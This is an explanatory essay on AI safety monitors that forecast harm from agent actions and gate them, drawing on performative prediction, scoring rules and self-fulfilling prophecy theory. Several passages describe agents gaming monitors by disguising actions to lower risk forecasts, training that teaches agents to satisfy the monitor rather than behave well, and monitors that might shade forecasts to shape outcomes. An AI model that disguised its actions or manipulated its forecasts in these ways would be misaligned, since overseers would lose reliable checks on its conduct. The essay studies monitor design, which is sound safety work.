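# When a monitor's predictions change the behaviour they predict

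## Monitors whose forecasts decide what happens

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files, sending messages and changing records. Some of these actions cause irreversible damage, so developers have begun to add a second model, called a monitor, that forecasts the chance that a proposed action will lead to a specified harm. If the forecast is too high, the action does not go ahead.

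A monitor's forecast of harm can lead to a block, which makes the agent do something else, so the harm may never occur. Researchers call such a forecast performative, meaning that it changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. A weather forecast is not performative, because it doesn't affect whether it rains. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a sentence such as "I promise" performs an act instead of describing one.

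### From proposal to outcome

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, write out the usual order of events as an algorithm. The agent proposes an action, and the monitor assesses its risk using the proposal, the task, the history so far and the safety rules. A fixed rule, the gate, then uses that assessment to decide whether the action runs, typically by comparing a number with a threshold. If the action is blocked, the agent gets feedback and proposes a revision, which the monitor assesses afresh, and a budget limits the number of rounds. The live environment changes only when an action passes, so the agent can make several proposals, and the monitor several forecasts, before one real step.

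A coding agent might, for example, propose a database migration, which changes the structure of a database that already holds data. The migration has a 0.30 chance of losing data if it runs as proposed. The gate blocks any action with a forecast above 0.10. If it blocks the migration, the agent revises it, perhaps by copying the affected tables first, and the chance of loss falls to 0.02.

The executed branch is what happens if the action goes ahead as proposed, and the blocked branch is what happens if the gate stops it, including whatever the agent does instead. The blocked branch still carries risk because the agent has a task to finish and will usually try another way.

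Published designs follow this pattern with variations. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictive guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. Its motivating case is an agent that changes a machine's base Python version to get one project running. The change looks harmless at first but later breaks system services that relied on the old version. In the guardrail, a language model predicts the short-term and long-term consequences of each candidate action and lists the safety policies the action would violate. A rule converts the list into a risk score, and if every candidate scores above a threshold, the agent receives the predicted risks and tries again. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a simpler gate that sorts each action into allowed, unrelated or unsafe and asks for a revision from the same state. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues,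 2026) adds a middle verdict, "hold", for cases where the evidence is weak or risk has built up over many harmless steps.

Most of these systems output a label or a severity score rather than a probability of harm. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) comes closer to the migration example. Its monitor describes an agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often past runs moved from each situation to the next, and uses those counts to compute the probability that the current run will stay safe. It intervenes when that probability drops below a threshold the user has chosen. The difference between a label and a probability matters little to the argument, because a verdict of "unsafe" affects events in the same way as a probability below the threshold.

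Gates of this kind are already in everyday use. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sends actions that would leave its restricted workspace to a separate reviewing agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 720 went to the reviewer and 7 were denied. After 4 denials the agent continued by a safer path, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar classifier for its coding agent, which usually looks for another route or asks for permission when blocked. The migration example is plausible in that setting, since deleting rows from a production database rates a 7 on the ten-point severity scale Anthropic used to grade real sessions.

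The proposal that has drawn the most theoretical attention predates these products. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggested using a non-agentic predictor as the guardrail, a model trained to explain and predict rather than to pursue goals. It would estimate the probability that a candidate action leads to harm, and the action could be blocked if the estimate exceeded a threshold. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, illustrate the idea with an agent seeking to deploy a software patch. The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole, and the surrounding software compares those estimates with preset limits. The design is called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops its central requirement, that training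 should never reward the predictor for the effects of its forecasts.

### Judging a probability

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that someone can check afterwards, such as "this migration loses data". A single outcome cannot refute a forecast of 0.30, because it allows for either result, so judging a forecaster takes many cases.

We can check whether the forecasts in those cases match the observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens in a share *s* of the occasions on which it gives a probability *s*. For example, about 30 in 100 of the actions that a calibrated monitor marks 0.30 end in harm. (Lin and colleagues use "calibrated" in another sense, for thresholds set from the scores that safe runs receive.) Calibration is useful, but a forecaster that always gives the overall frequency can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative,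 as Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*. Suppose that 5 per cent of all proposed migrations would lose data if executed. A monitor that returns 0.05 for every migration is calibrated on those executions, but with a threshold of 0.10 it never blocks any of them, including the migration with the 0.30 risk.

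Scoring each forecast against its outcome catches this. The Brier loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Suppose the agent's migration runs as proposed, with no gate, and the monitor forecasts a 0.30 probability of data loss. The Brier loss is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if data is lost and (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if it is not. If the true probability of data loss is also 0.30, the expected loss is 0.30 × 0.49 + 0.70 × 0.09 = 0.21. Understating the danger at 0.10 or exaggerating it at 0.50 would raise the expected loss to 0.25.

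That the honest number wins is no accident of the figures. If the true probability is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected Brier loss works out as

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term is the penalty for departing from the truth, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A scoring rule is proper if the true probability always earns the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast ties with it. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with being the first to look, in 1950, for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is also strictly proper.

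The guarantee assumes that *q* stays fixed while the forecaster picks *p*, which is a natural assumption in meteorology. The first term, q(1 − q), measures the event's own uncertainty. It is largest for a coin toss and close to zero for a near-certainty. A weather forecaster can't change this term, but a monitor attached to a gate might be able to, because the *p* it reports helps determine *q*.

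### Observing a forecast and setting one

To describe precisely how a forecast affects the outcome, we need to distinguish between observing a quantity's value and setting it. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the notation do(x) for setting a quantity to x by intervention, so that its usual causes no longer affect it.

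Now consider a forecast of 0.05 in the logs of a good monitor. It is evidence that the action was fairly safe, since the monitor examined the action and arrived at a low number. But suppose an engineer overrides the monitor and types in 0.05 for the migration. The typed number carries no evidence about the migration at all. What it does is open the gate, and the migration runs with its full risk:

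P(data loss | do(forecast = 0.05)) = 0.30.

If the engineer types in 0.30 instead, the gate blocks, the agent revises, and

P(data loss | do(forecast = 0.30)) = 0.02.

For this migration, a higher forecast makes the result safer. The records of a forecaster with no influence would probably show the opposite, with harm more frequent when forecasts were higher.

In the causal chain behind these figures, the contents of the proposed migration shape the forecast, the forecast determines the gate's decision, the decision determines which action runs, and that action determines whether data is lost. The contents also affect the outcome directly, because a badly written migration is dangerous whether or not a monitor looks at it. Without the gate, only that direct effect would remain, and the forecast would have no effect on the outcome, just as the barometer has no effect on the weather.

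A bare gate responds only to which side of 0.10 the forecast falls on, so 0.11 and 0.95 have the same effect, as do 0.09 and 0.01. An error in the forecast therefore changes what happens only if it moves the number across the threshold, however large or small the error is.

### How a forecast reaches behaviour

Blocking is the most obvious of at least five ways a forecast can change what happens, and these work at different speeds.

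- The gate blocks the action, so the outcome of the original proposal never comes about.
- The agent receives feedback. In Codex a denial comes with a rationale, which Trębacz and colleagues intend as enough guidance for the agent to continue safely without the user. Here the content of the assessment can matter and not just its side of the threshold: a warning about missing backups invites a different revision from a warning about the wrong database. Feedback can also work with no gate at all. Zhao and colleagues compare the enforced arrangement with an advisory one, in which the agent decides whether to consult the monitor and is free to ignore what it gets back.
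- The agent adapts over time. After several denials in one session, or after training alongside a monitor, it may propose safer actions, or it may propose actions that merely look safer. OpenAI watches for attempts to game its reviewer and automatically stops a run after repeated denials. People do the same with scoring models: Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of bank customers who change their payment patterns because they know a model is assessing them.
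- Developers retrain the monitor on the records of its own deployment. Those records show how the revised migration turned out and contain nothing about how the original would have turned out, so each new version of the monitor learns from events that its predecessor shaped.
- People act on the forecast. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Anthropic's coding agent falls back to asking its user to approve actions by hand. A user who has just seen a string of blocks may well decide differently from one who has not.

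The last route is the most familiar outside AI safety, and it shows that a forecast can make the predicted outcome either more or less likely. Some school districts in the United States predict which students are unlikely to graduate and spend extra resources on them so that the prediction fails. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the migration example, as with the schools, the forecast works against the harm it predicts, but the definition of a performative forecast doesn't require this.

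### Three separate questions

Getting from "the forecast affects the outcome" to "the monitor will manipulate outcomes" takes two further steps, and each can fail.

Whether a forecast changes the outcome depends on the deployment, meaning the gate, the agent and the people around them. With an enforced gate, the forecast changes the outcome whenever it stops an action the agent would otherwise have taken. How much this improves safety has to be measured.

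Whether a monitor's score rewards changing the behaviour it predicts depends on how developers train the monitor, and in particular on whether its forecasts have already affected the outcomes used to score them. Chen and colleagues trained a small version of their guardrail on about 1,500 examples of predictions by larger models. Wang and Wei fit their model to recorded runs before the monitor is deployed. In both cases the finished monitor changes what agents do, but its training doesn't score it on the results of its own interventions. That is no longer true once a developer feeds outcomes from live, gated use back into training, which is a natural step because those are the most realistic data available.

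Bengio and colleagues describe a general worry that a system maximising the long-run accuracy of its predictions might find that making the world more predictable is a good strategy. But rewarding a behaviour does not guarantee that a model learns it. Training may never have produced cases in which shading a forecast improved the score, or the gain may have been too small and noisy to affect what the model learned. Finding out whether a particular monitor has learned to shade its forecasts requires examining the model itself, as well as how the gate works and how the score is calculated.

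## How agents respond to a monitor's forecast

Whether a gate improves safety depends on what the agent does after it is blocked. It may find a better way to do the task, give up, or propose nearly the same thing again. The most direct evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who ran the same agents with and without a monitor, then altered the monitor's output to find out what the agents were reacting to.

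### Advice and enforcement

Zhao and colleagues compared the advisory and enforced arrangements with a no-prediction setting, in which the agent works alone. Four language models served as agents, and in the main comparison each also acted as its own monitor.

The agents worked in two test environments. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 210 digital workflows in areas such as finance, healthcare and software engineering, each with tools and records that the agent should leave alone. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 388 hazards in 161 simulated household scenarios. It checks for each hazard before or after the step that makes it dangerous, so an agent fails if it puts an apple on a stained plate and wipes the plate afterwards, even though the final scene looks fine.

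For the workflows, the safety score starts at 100 and drops when the agent uses a forbidden tool, opens an off-limits record or improperly discloses information. Task completion is also scored out of 100, with partial credit. A third score measures whether the agent chose suitable tools and used them efficiently. For the household tasks, the main measure is confirmed safe success, the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task and passed the safety checks.

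| Agent (workflows) | Safety: no prediction | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: no prediction | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

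The gate raised the safety scores of all four agents. GPT-5.6-Terra gained 5.8 points in safety and lost 4.7 in completion, while GLM had the largest safety gain and the largest completion loss. Advice lowered the safety scores of two agents.

These scores have no error margins, but the study's baselines give a rough idea of the noise. Zhao and colleagues repeated the workflow comparison with Qwen as the agent and two other models as monitors, running a separate no-prediction baseline each time. The three baselines were 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 even though none involved a monitor, so a shift of a point or two means little. The gate also helped with the other two monitors, by 2.7 and 3.7 points, and advice again lowered Qwen's safety, by 5.9 and 4.8 points.

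The household results are weaker and noisier. Under the gate, Gemini's confirmed safe success rose from 20.4 to 33.0 per cent, but the other three agents did slightly or somewhat worse. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the monitor in the advice setting, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower than in the setting with no monitor. Either chance or the mere mention of a monitor caused that difference. Only Gemini's gain is clearly larger than it, and GLM's loss of 7.1 points is marginal.

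On the workflows, enforcement also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) as running the agent alone, and on the household tasks it used 3.2 times as many.

Agents consulted the monitor in 25 to 47 per cent of workflow runs, and they changed their next proposal after 88 to 95 per cent of the consultations that Zhao and colleagues could trace. But the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0 to 20 per cent, so a forecast can strongly affect what agents do and still do very little good.

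Poor forecasts are one reason agents discount a monitor, and in that case discounting it may be sensible. Zhao and colleagues had seven models forecast the risk of actions in recorded runs, up to six actions ahead on the workflows and three in the household. Overall accuracy often looked respectable because most actions were harmless. A monitor that gives every migration a risk of 0.05 looks accurate for the same reason. But the share of risky actions that the models caught was often much lower, and for several models it dropped sharply beyond the first step.

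### Tampering with the forecast

Zhao and colleagues kept the enforced gate but altered the feedback, to separate the effect of a forecast's content from the effect of the interruption. One version removed the explanation and advice. Another replaced them with an irrelevant remark, such as a note that the workspace contains several folders. A third used vague filler of about the same length as the original, and a fourth garbled the key words. In all four, the monitor's real verdict still controlled the gate, but the agent could no longer learn why an action was blocked.

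Full inversion also reversed the verdict, so the gate let through actions the monitor judged risky and blocked those it judged safe. In a final condition, Zhao and colleagues ran the proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and used the observed result instead of the forecast.

| Feedback to Qwen3.5-27B | What controls the gate | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, agent alone | No gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
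| Normal forecast | Monitor's verdict | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant remark | Monitor's verdict | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Full inversion | Reversed verdict | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | Outcome of the trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Compared with the normal forecast, the irrelevant remark raised safety by 3.5 points and cut completion by 10.5. The gate still stopped the agent wherever the monitor predicted danger, but a note about folders was no help in publishing a report. The agent probably got stuck more often as a result, and an agent that gets less done also has fewer chances to break a rule.

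In the extreme case of full inversion, the gate blocks actions that look safe, and since most actions are harmless, it blocks nearly everything. With Gemini as the agent, the safety score was a perfect 100, but the completion score was 4.7. An agent that does nothing commits no violations, so the safety score doesn't distinguish inaction from caution.

Liu and colleagues guard against this in their benchmark's overall score, which multiplies safety by a weighted sum in which completion counts most. Multiplying the two averages in the table gives a crude equivalent of 64 for Qwen alone, 70 with the normal forecast, 64 with the irrelevant remark and 12 under full inversion. By this measure, the gate had no net benefit for this agent once the explanation was taken away.

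So part of the safety gain comes from the interruption itself, whatever the accompanying text. The size of that part is harder to determine, because the gate still blocked actions based on the monitor's verdict in every condition that didn't reverse it. A gate that blocked actions at random, as often as the real one, would separate the effect of the monitor's judgement from the effect of interruption, but Zhao and colleagues did not include one.

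Empty, irrelevant and garbled feedback all raised GLM's safety score and lowered its completion score, as they did for Qwen. For Gemini, the same three alterations lowered both scores, which suggests that Gemini was using the feedback's content.

The sandbox results fit that reading. Qwen and GLM were no safer with sandbox evidence than with ordinary forecasts, while Gemini's safety rose from 72.2 to 82.4 and its task completion rose slightly. Better information can therefore improve the behaviour of an agent that uses it. But Gemini still committed violations, because a trial run shows only what a single action does under the available checks, and a task can go wrong several steps later.

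### Turning a warning into a new plan

Some guardrails are designed mainly around the feedback they give the agent. After a high forecast from SafePred, Chen and colleagues' guardrail for computer-using agents, the agent must propose another action for the current step and revise its written plan for the whole task to take account of the warning. For the agent that proposed changing a machine's base Python version, the warning would rule out that change, and the new plan might begin by creating a separate environment for the project. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a similar loop with three verdicts: proceed, update and refuse. An update sends the agent back to replan, and a refusal ends the task.

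With SafePred, a GPT-4o agent's compliance with safety policies on 100 computer tasks rose from 87 to 99 per cent, and its success rate rose from 22 to 35 per cent. On a second benchmark, in which attackers plant instructions in web pages, both rates reached 97.6 per cent. Safety and task success conflict less on this benchmark because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions is also likely to fail at its own task.

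Chen and colleagues also tested the system with each level of guidance removed in turn, on tasks where the harm comes late. Without the step-level warning, compliance was 100 per cent but success was only 15.9 per cent. Without the plan revision, success was 20.5 per cent. They compare these rates with 35 per cent for the full system, but that appears to be its rate over all 100 tasks. Their other figures imply that the full system succeeded on 11 of the 44 late-harm tasks, compared with 7 without the warning, 9 without the plan revision and 10 for the agent with no guardrail. The pattern agrees with the irrelevant-text result, but the numbers are too small to strengthen it much.

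*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using a gate that applies formal rules instead of forecasts. It tested five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks, comparing denials that said only that the call did not run with denials that named the broken rule and added a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. When given reasons, agents repeated themselves less, and blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The number of denied actions that agents later carried out properly, after meeting the missing requirement, rose from 34 to 48, or from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent of denied actions. Task success rose from 68.9 to 70.9 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

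In the migration example, the risk after a block was 0.02 because the agent copied the tables first. The risk that a monitor forecasts for the blocked branch therefore depends on the agent and what it learns from the denial, not just on the migration. That risk could change if the monitor worded its warnings differently.

### Low forecasts as reassurance

A low forecast can change behaviour without blocking anything. In one run that Zhao and colleagues reproduce, an agent had prepared a compliance report and asked the monitor about it. The monitor forecast zero risk. The agent cited this as a reason to go ahead and filed the report unchanged, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. Another agent treated a zero-risk forecast as confirmation that it had met the conditions for disputing a platform's decision, and that run also contained a violation. In a third case, the agent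 had already verified the claims it was about to publish, and the reassurance did no harm.

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) found a related habit outside safety research. They let agents try out moves in an exact copy of a game, navigation task or robot task before committing to them. Average success fell for six of the nine models, and forcing agents to simulate before acting made results worse. In separate tests on questions about images, agents tended to form a single guess and use a simulator to confirm it, which could reinforce a wrong guess. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should simulate several alternatives and compare them.

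In one household run with an enforced gate, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the pour, and the monitor advised switching the strip off first. The simulator doesn't allow that, so the attempt failed and the agent proposed pouring again. The hazard hadn't changed, but this time the monitor put the risk at 0.45, below the run's blocking threshold of 0.7, and the agent poured the water beside the live strip. An agent that keeps proposing actions gives a fallible monitor more chances to let a hazardous one through.

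Zhao and colleagues chose these four runs as illustrations, so the runs show how a forecast can mislead an agent but not how often this happens. A model's written reasoning also may not reveal what caused its action.

### Agents that adapt to the rule

The agents in these experiments were off-the-shelf models, and some hardly bothered to consult the monitor. Theorists have mostly studied a more calculating kind of agent, which knows the rule and wants to pass. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, describes a game between a Jury, which chooses a classifier, and a Contestant, which can alter its own features at a cost before the Jury classifies it. If the Contestant starts with features x and the classifier is f, it chooses the altered features x′ that maximise

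value of the verdict f(x′) − cost of changing x into x′.

The Jury wants its verdicts on the altered features to match the correct answers for the original features, and it must choose f knowing that the Contestant will respond this way.

Suppose an agent gains 1 from passing the gate but loses 0.2 for each 0.01 that it lowers the forecast by disguising its action. It is then willing to lower the forecast by up to 0.05, so with a threshold of 0.10, actions with an undisguised forecast of up to 0.15 get through. A designer who foresees this can lower the threshold to 0.05, which again blocks everything above 0.10. But an honest agent with an acceptable action at 0.08 must then take the loss from disguising it or be blocked.

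The example assumes that the agent changes only how the action looks. An agent can also lower the forecast by lowering the risk, as when it copies the tables before a migration, and a designer should welcome that response. The forecast falls in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) extends the theory to agents that can improve as well as game the classifier, and lists causal models for telling the two apart as future work.

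Agents rarely know the exact rule a monitor applies. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), the agent has to estimate the classifier from examples, and in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), agents respond to a weighted average of past classifiers because they can't observe the current one. A coding agent that has received several denials in a session similarly has to estimate the monitor's rule from those denials. Training could make its estimate much more accurate, and training an agent against a monitor can teach it to satisfy the monitor instead of behaving well.

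### Trust that depends on past accuracy

An agent that is free to ignore forecasts also has to decide how far to believe them. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, model this decision with Bayes' rule. Each agent has its own expectation of how its neighbours will act and also receives a public forecast of their actions. After each round it updates its trust τ, the probability it gives to the forecaster being the better guide:

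new τ = τF / (τF + (1 − τ)E),

where F is the probability that the forecast gave to what the neighbours did, and E is the probability that the agent's own expectation gave to it. An agent with trust of 0.5 that sees a forecaster give 0.9 to the actual outcome, against its own 0.6, raises its trust to 0.6. If the forecaster had given 0.2, trust would have dropped to 0.25.

The agents play a game in which they face a shared danger. Each can make a sacrifice to cooperate, and if too few do, everyone risks losing what they have. Cooperating makes sense for an agent only if it expects the group to be exactly one cooperator short without it.

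Suppose 100 agents need 50 cooperators and fully trust the forecaster. If it predicts 70 cooperators, each agent concludes that the group will manage without its help, so nobody cooperates and the forecast is wrong. If it predicts 30, each agent concludes that the effort is hopeless, and again nobody cooperates. The forecaster then retrains on this outcome and predicts that nobody will cooperate, which is accurate and stays so. A prediction of exactly 50 would also have come true, with a far better result, but a forecaster that starts from a random guess will seldom arrive at it. Góis and colleagues prove that when everyone belongs to one group and trusts the forecasts completely, this retraining settles within two steps, and the probability of ending with no cooperation approaches 1 as the group grows.

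In simulations on networks of 20 agents whose trust could change, forecasters trained for accuracy again produced very little cooperation unless the required number of cooperators was low. Forecasters trained for welfare did better by giving less accurate forecasts, which reduce agents' trust. In a three-agent version, the best strategy for welfare was to alternate between misleading the agents and regaining their trust.

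A single agent and its monitor face no such coordination problem, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Trust also matters less under an enforced gate, which stops both sceptical and trusting agents, although a sceptical agent may make less use of the explanation. The gap between accuracy and welfare can still occur with a single agent. In Gemini's runs under the inverted gate, a forecaster that always predicted "no violation" would have been right every time, even though the agent finished almost none of its work.

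## Forecasts that make themselves true or false

Social scientists studied forecasts that make themselves true long before anyone attached a monitor to an agent. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) gave the standard example, an imaginary bank run in 1932. The Last National Bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queues alarm other depositors, and the bank fails within two days.

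Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief leading to behaviour that "makes the originally false conception come true". Someone who predicted a bank's failure can then cite the failure as proof of having been right all along, which Merton called a "reign of error". He applied the idea mainly to racial prejudice. White unionists excluded Black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers. Exclusion left those workers with few other jobs, so many of them did work for firms whose employees were on strike, and the unionists took this as confirmation. As evidence that exclusion led to the strikebreaking, Merton noted that strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted them.

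In a footnote, Merton named the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because it changes behaviour. Most writers now call it self-defeating. Merton thought both kinds occurred only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) recounts that the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed and pointed to fire-control systems, which aim guns and obey only natural laws. A monitor with a gate is similar, because its forecast can change the outcome with no person involved.

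### Telling the cases apart

Merton's definitions cover predictions that come out true or false, but a monitor gives a probability. To adapt them, let q(p) be the true probability of harm once a forecast of p has had its effect, or P(harm | do(forecast = p)) in Pearl's notation. Let q₀ be the probability of harm if nobody made or used a forecast. A forecast is correct if p = q(p), which makes p a fixed point of q. Comparing p, q(p) and q₀ gives five cases.

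| Kind of forecast | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling | p = q(p), but q(p) ≠ q₀ | A rumour gives a sound bank a 0.95 chance of failing, and the run makes that the true chance |
| Self-defeating | p = q₀, but q(p) ≠ q₀ | The monitor forecasts 0.30 for the migration, the gate blocks it, and the true chance becomes 0.02 |
| Merely influential | p, q(p) and q₀ all differ | The monitor forecasts 0.60 for the same migration, with the same result |
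| Merely wrong | q(p) = q₀, but p differs | The monitor forecasts 0.05, the migration runs, and the true chance is 0.30 |
| True for independent reasons | p = q(p) = q₀ | The monitor forecasts 0.04 for a migration with a 0.04 risk, which runs as it would have anyway |

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses a looser formal definition that counts every forecast with p ≠ q(p) as self-defeating. The definition covers forecasts of both 0.05 and 0.30, although 0.05 is a mistake and 0.30 is a good assessment of the migration as the agent proposed it.

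A forecast can move behaviour towards what it predicts without coming true. In *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, Lowe (2018) imagines an experiment in which some participants hear a prediction that nobody will contribute to a shared fund. They give about 20 per cent of their resources, while participants who haven't heard it give about 50 per cent. The prediction is false for both groups, but hearing it brings contributions much closer to zero.

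The last row of the table doesn't show how the outcome came about. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, call a prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy when someone finds it credible enough to use and using it produces the predicted result. In one example, a teacher expects a student to succeed and sets harder exercises, and the student succeeds because of them. Without the exercises, the student would have found some other motivation and succeeded anyway. King and Mertens count this as self-fulfilling, but comparing q(p) with q₀ can't detect it because the two are equal.

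They also distinguish a prediction's effect on an event from its effect on how people record the event. When police send extra officers to an area because of a high crime forecast, they record more offences there even if no more are committed. A monitor could have the same effect if the people who label harm see its forecasts and look harder at actions with high forecasts. The forecasts would then match the labels better than they matched the actual harm.

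### Whether a public forecast can be correct

Even when publishing a forecast changes the outcome, a correct public forecast exists as long as the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast. Two papers showed this in 1954, using a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. They were replying to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that the effect of forecasts on outcomes made economic forecasting impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, as *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, recounts. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, considered a public forecast of a price, which changes what suppliers expect and so changes the price. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which may win votes for the leader (a bandwagon effect) or for the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect).

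When the forecast is a single number, a graph can prove this. The graph is a square with the forecast along the bottom, from 0 to 1, and the resulting outcome up the side, also from 0 to 1. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where the forecast and the outcome are equal. A continuous response is an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge. The curve can't start below the diagonal, which begins at the bottom of the square, or end above it, since it finishes at the top. The curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

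Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50 lowers the candidate's share by a quarter of a point, because some voters sympathise with the underdog. A forecast of 60 lowers the share by 2.5 points, to 57.5 per cent, while a forecast of 58 lowers it by 2 points, to 58 per cent. By the definitions above, the forecast of 60 is self-defeating and the forecast of 58 is self-fulfilling, so a self-fulfilling forecast needn't involve any error or bad faith.

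The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster must know the whole response curve, including how much people will believe the forecast. If voters only half believed it, so that each additional point in the forecast lowered the result by an eighth of a point, the correct forecast would be about 58.9.

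Economists and sociologists have also disputed how often the result applies. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the sociologist Richard Henshel's objection that real people do not respond continuously, so the theorem rarely applies. Grunberg still held in 1986 that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves.

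### What a threshold does

For a gate there is no need to settle that dispute, because a threshold is discontinuous by design. In the running example,

q(p) = 0.30 if p ≤ 0.10, and q(p) = 0.02 if p > 0.10.

In the square, the response is flat at 0.30 for forecasts below 0.10, then drops to 0.02 and stays there. The drop takes it from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. If the monitor forecasts 0.30, the gate blocks and the true rate is 0.02. If it forecasts 0.02, the gate opens and the true rate is 0.30. Every other forecast is wrong in one of these two ways, so no unconditional forecast is correct.

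Whether this problem arises depends on the risk e if the action is executed, the risk b if it is blocked, and the threshold t. A forecast of e can be correct only if it opens the gate, which requires e ≤ t, and a forecast of b can be correct only if it closes the gate, which requires b > t. No other forecast can be correct, because e and b are the only possible rates.

| | Blocking leads to low risk (b ≤ t) | Blocking leads to high risk (b > t) |
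|---|---|---|
| Executing is low risk (e ≤ t) | One correct forecast, e | Two correct forecasts, e and b |
| Executing is high risk (e > t) | No correct forecast | One correct forecast, b |

Developers build gates for the bottom left cell, where the action is dangerous and the agent has a safe alternative. So an unconditional forecast has no correct value in the cases where the gate is most useful.

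A developer could restore continuity by having the gate block at random, with a probability that rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 0.05 to 1 at a forecast of 0.15. The migration would then have a correct forecast of about 0.116, at which the gate blocks about two-thirds of the time. But this number depends mostly on the gate. As the developer narrows the range around 0.10, the correct forecast approaches 0.10 for every action in the bottom left cell, whether its risk if executed is 0.15 or 0.95. The monitor is then not much use, because it gives all these actions nearly the same forecast.

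Randomising the forecast doesn't help much either. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an efficient algorithm can always find a randomised forecaster that is calibrated on average, however abruptly outcomes respond to forecasts. For the migration, such a forecaster could give 0.10 29 per cent of the time and 0.101 the other 71 per cent. The average forecast and the average rate of data loss would both be about 0.10. But 30 per cent of the migrations given 0.10 would lose data, compared with only 2 per cent of those given 0.101. The forecaster looks calibrated only if forecasts this close are treated as the same.

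Perdomo uses a similar construction to show that forecasts can be well calibrated and still poor. The event is one percentage point more likely than any forecast up to 0.5 and one point less likely than any higher forecast. A forecaster that switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every test that treats nearby forecasts alike. Its Brier loss is about 0.25, the worst possible in that setting. A forecast of 0 would be slightly wrong, since the event would happen 1 per cent of the time, but its loss would be only 0.01.

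### When two forecasts are correct

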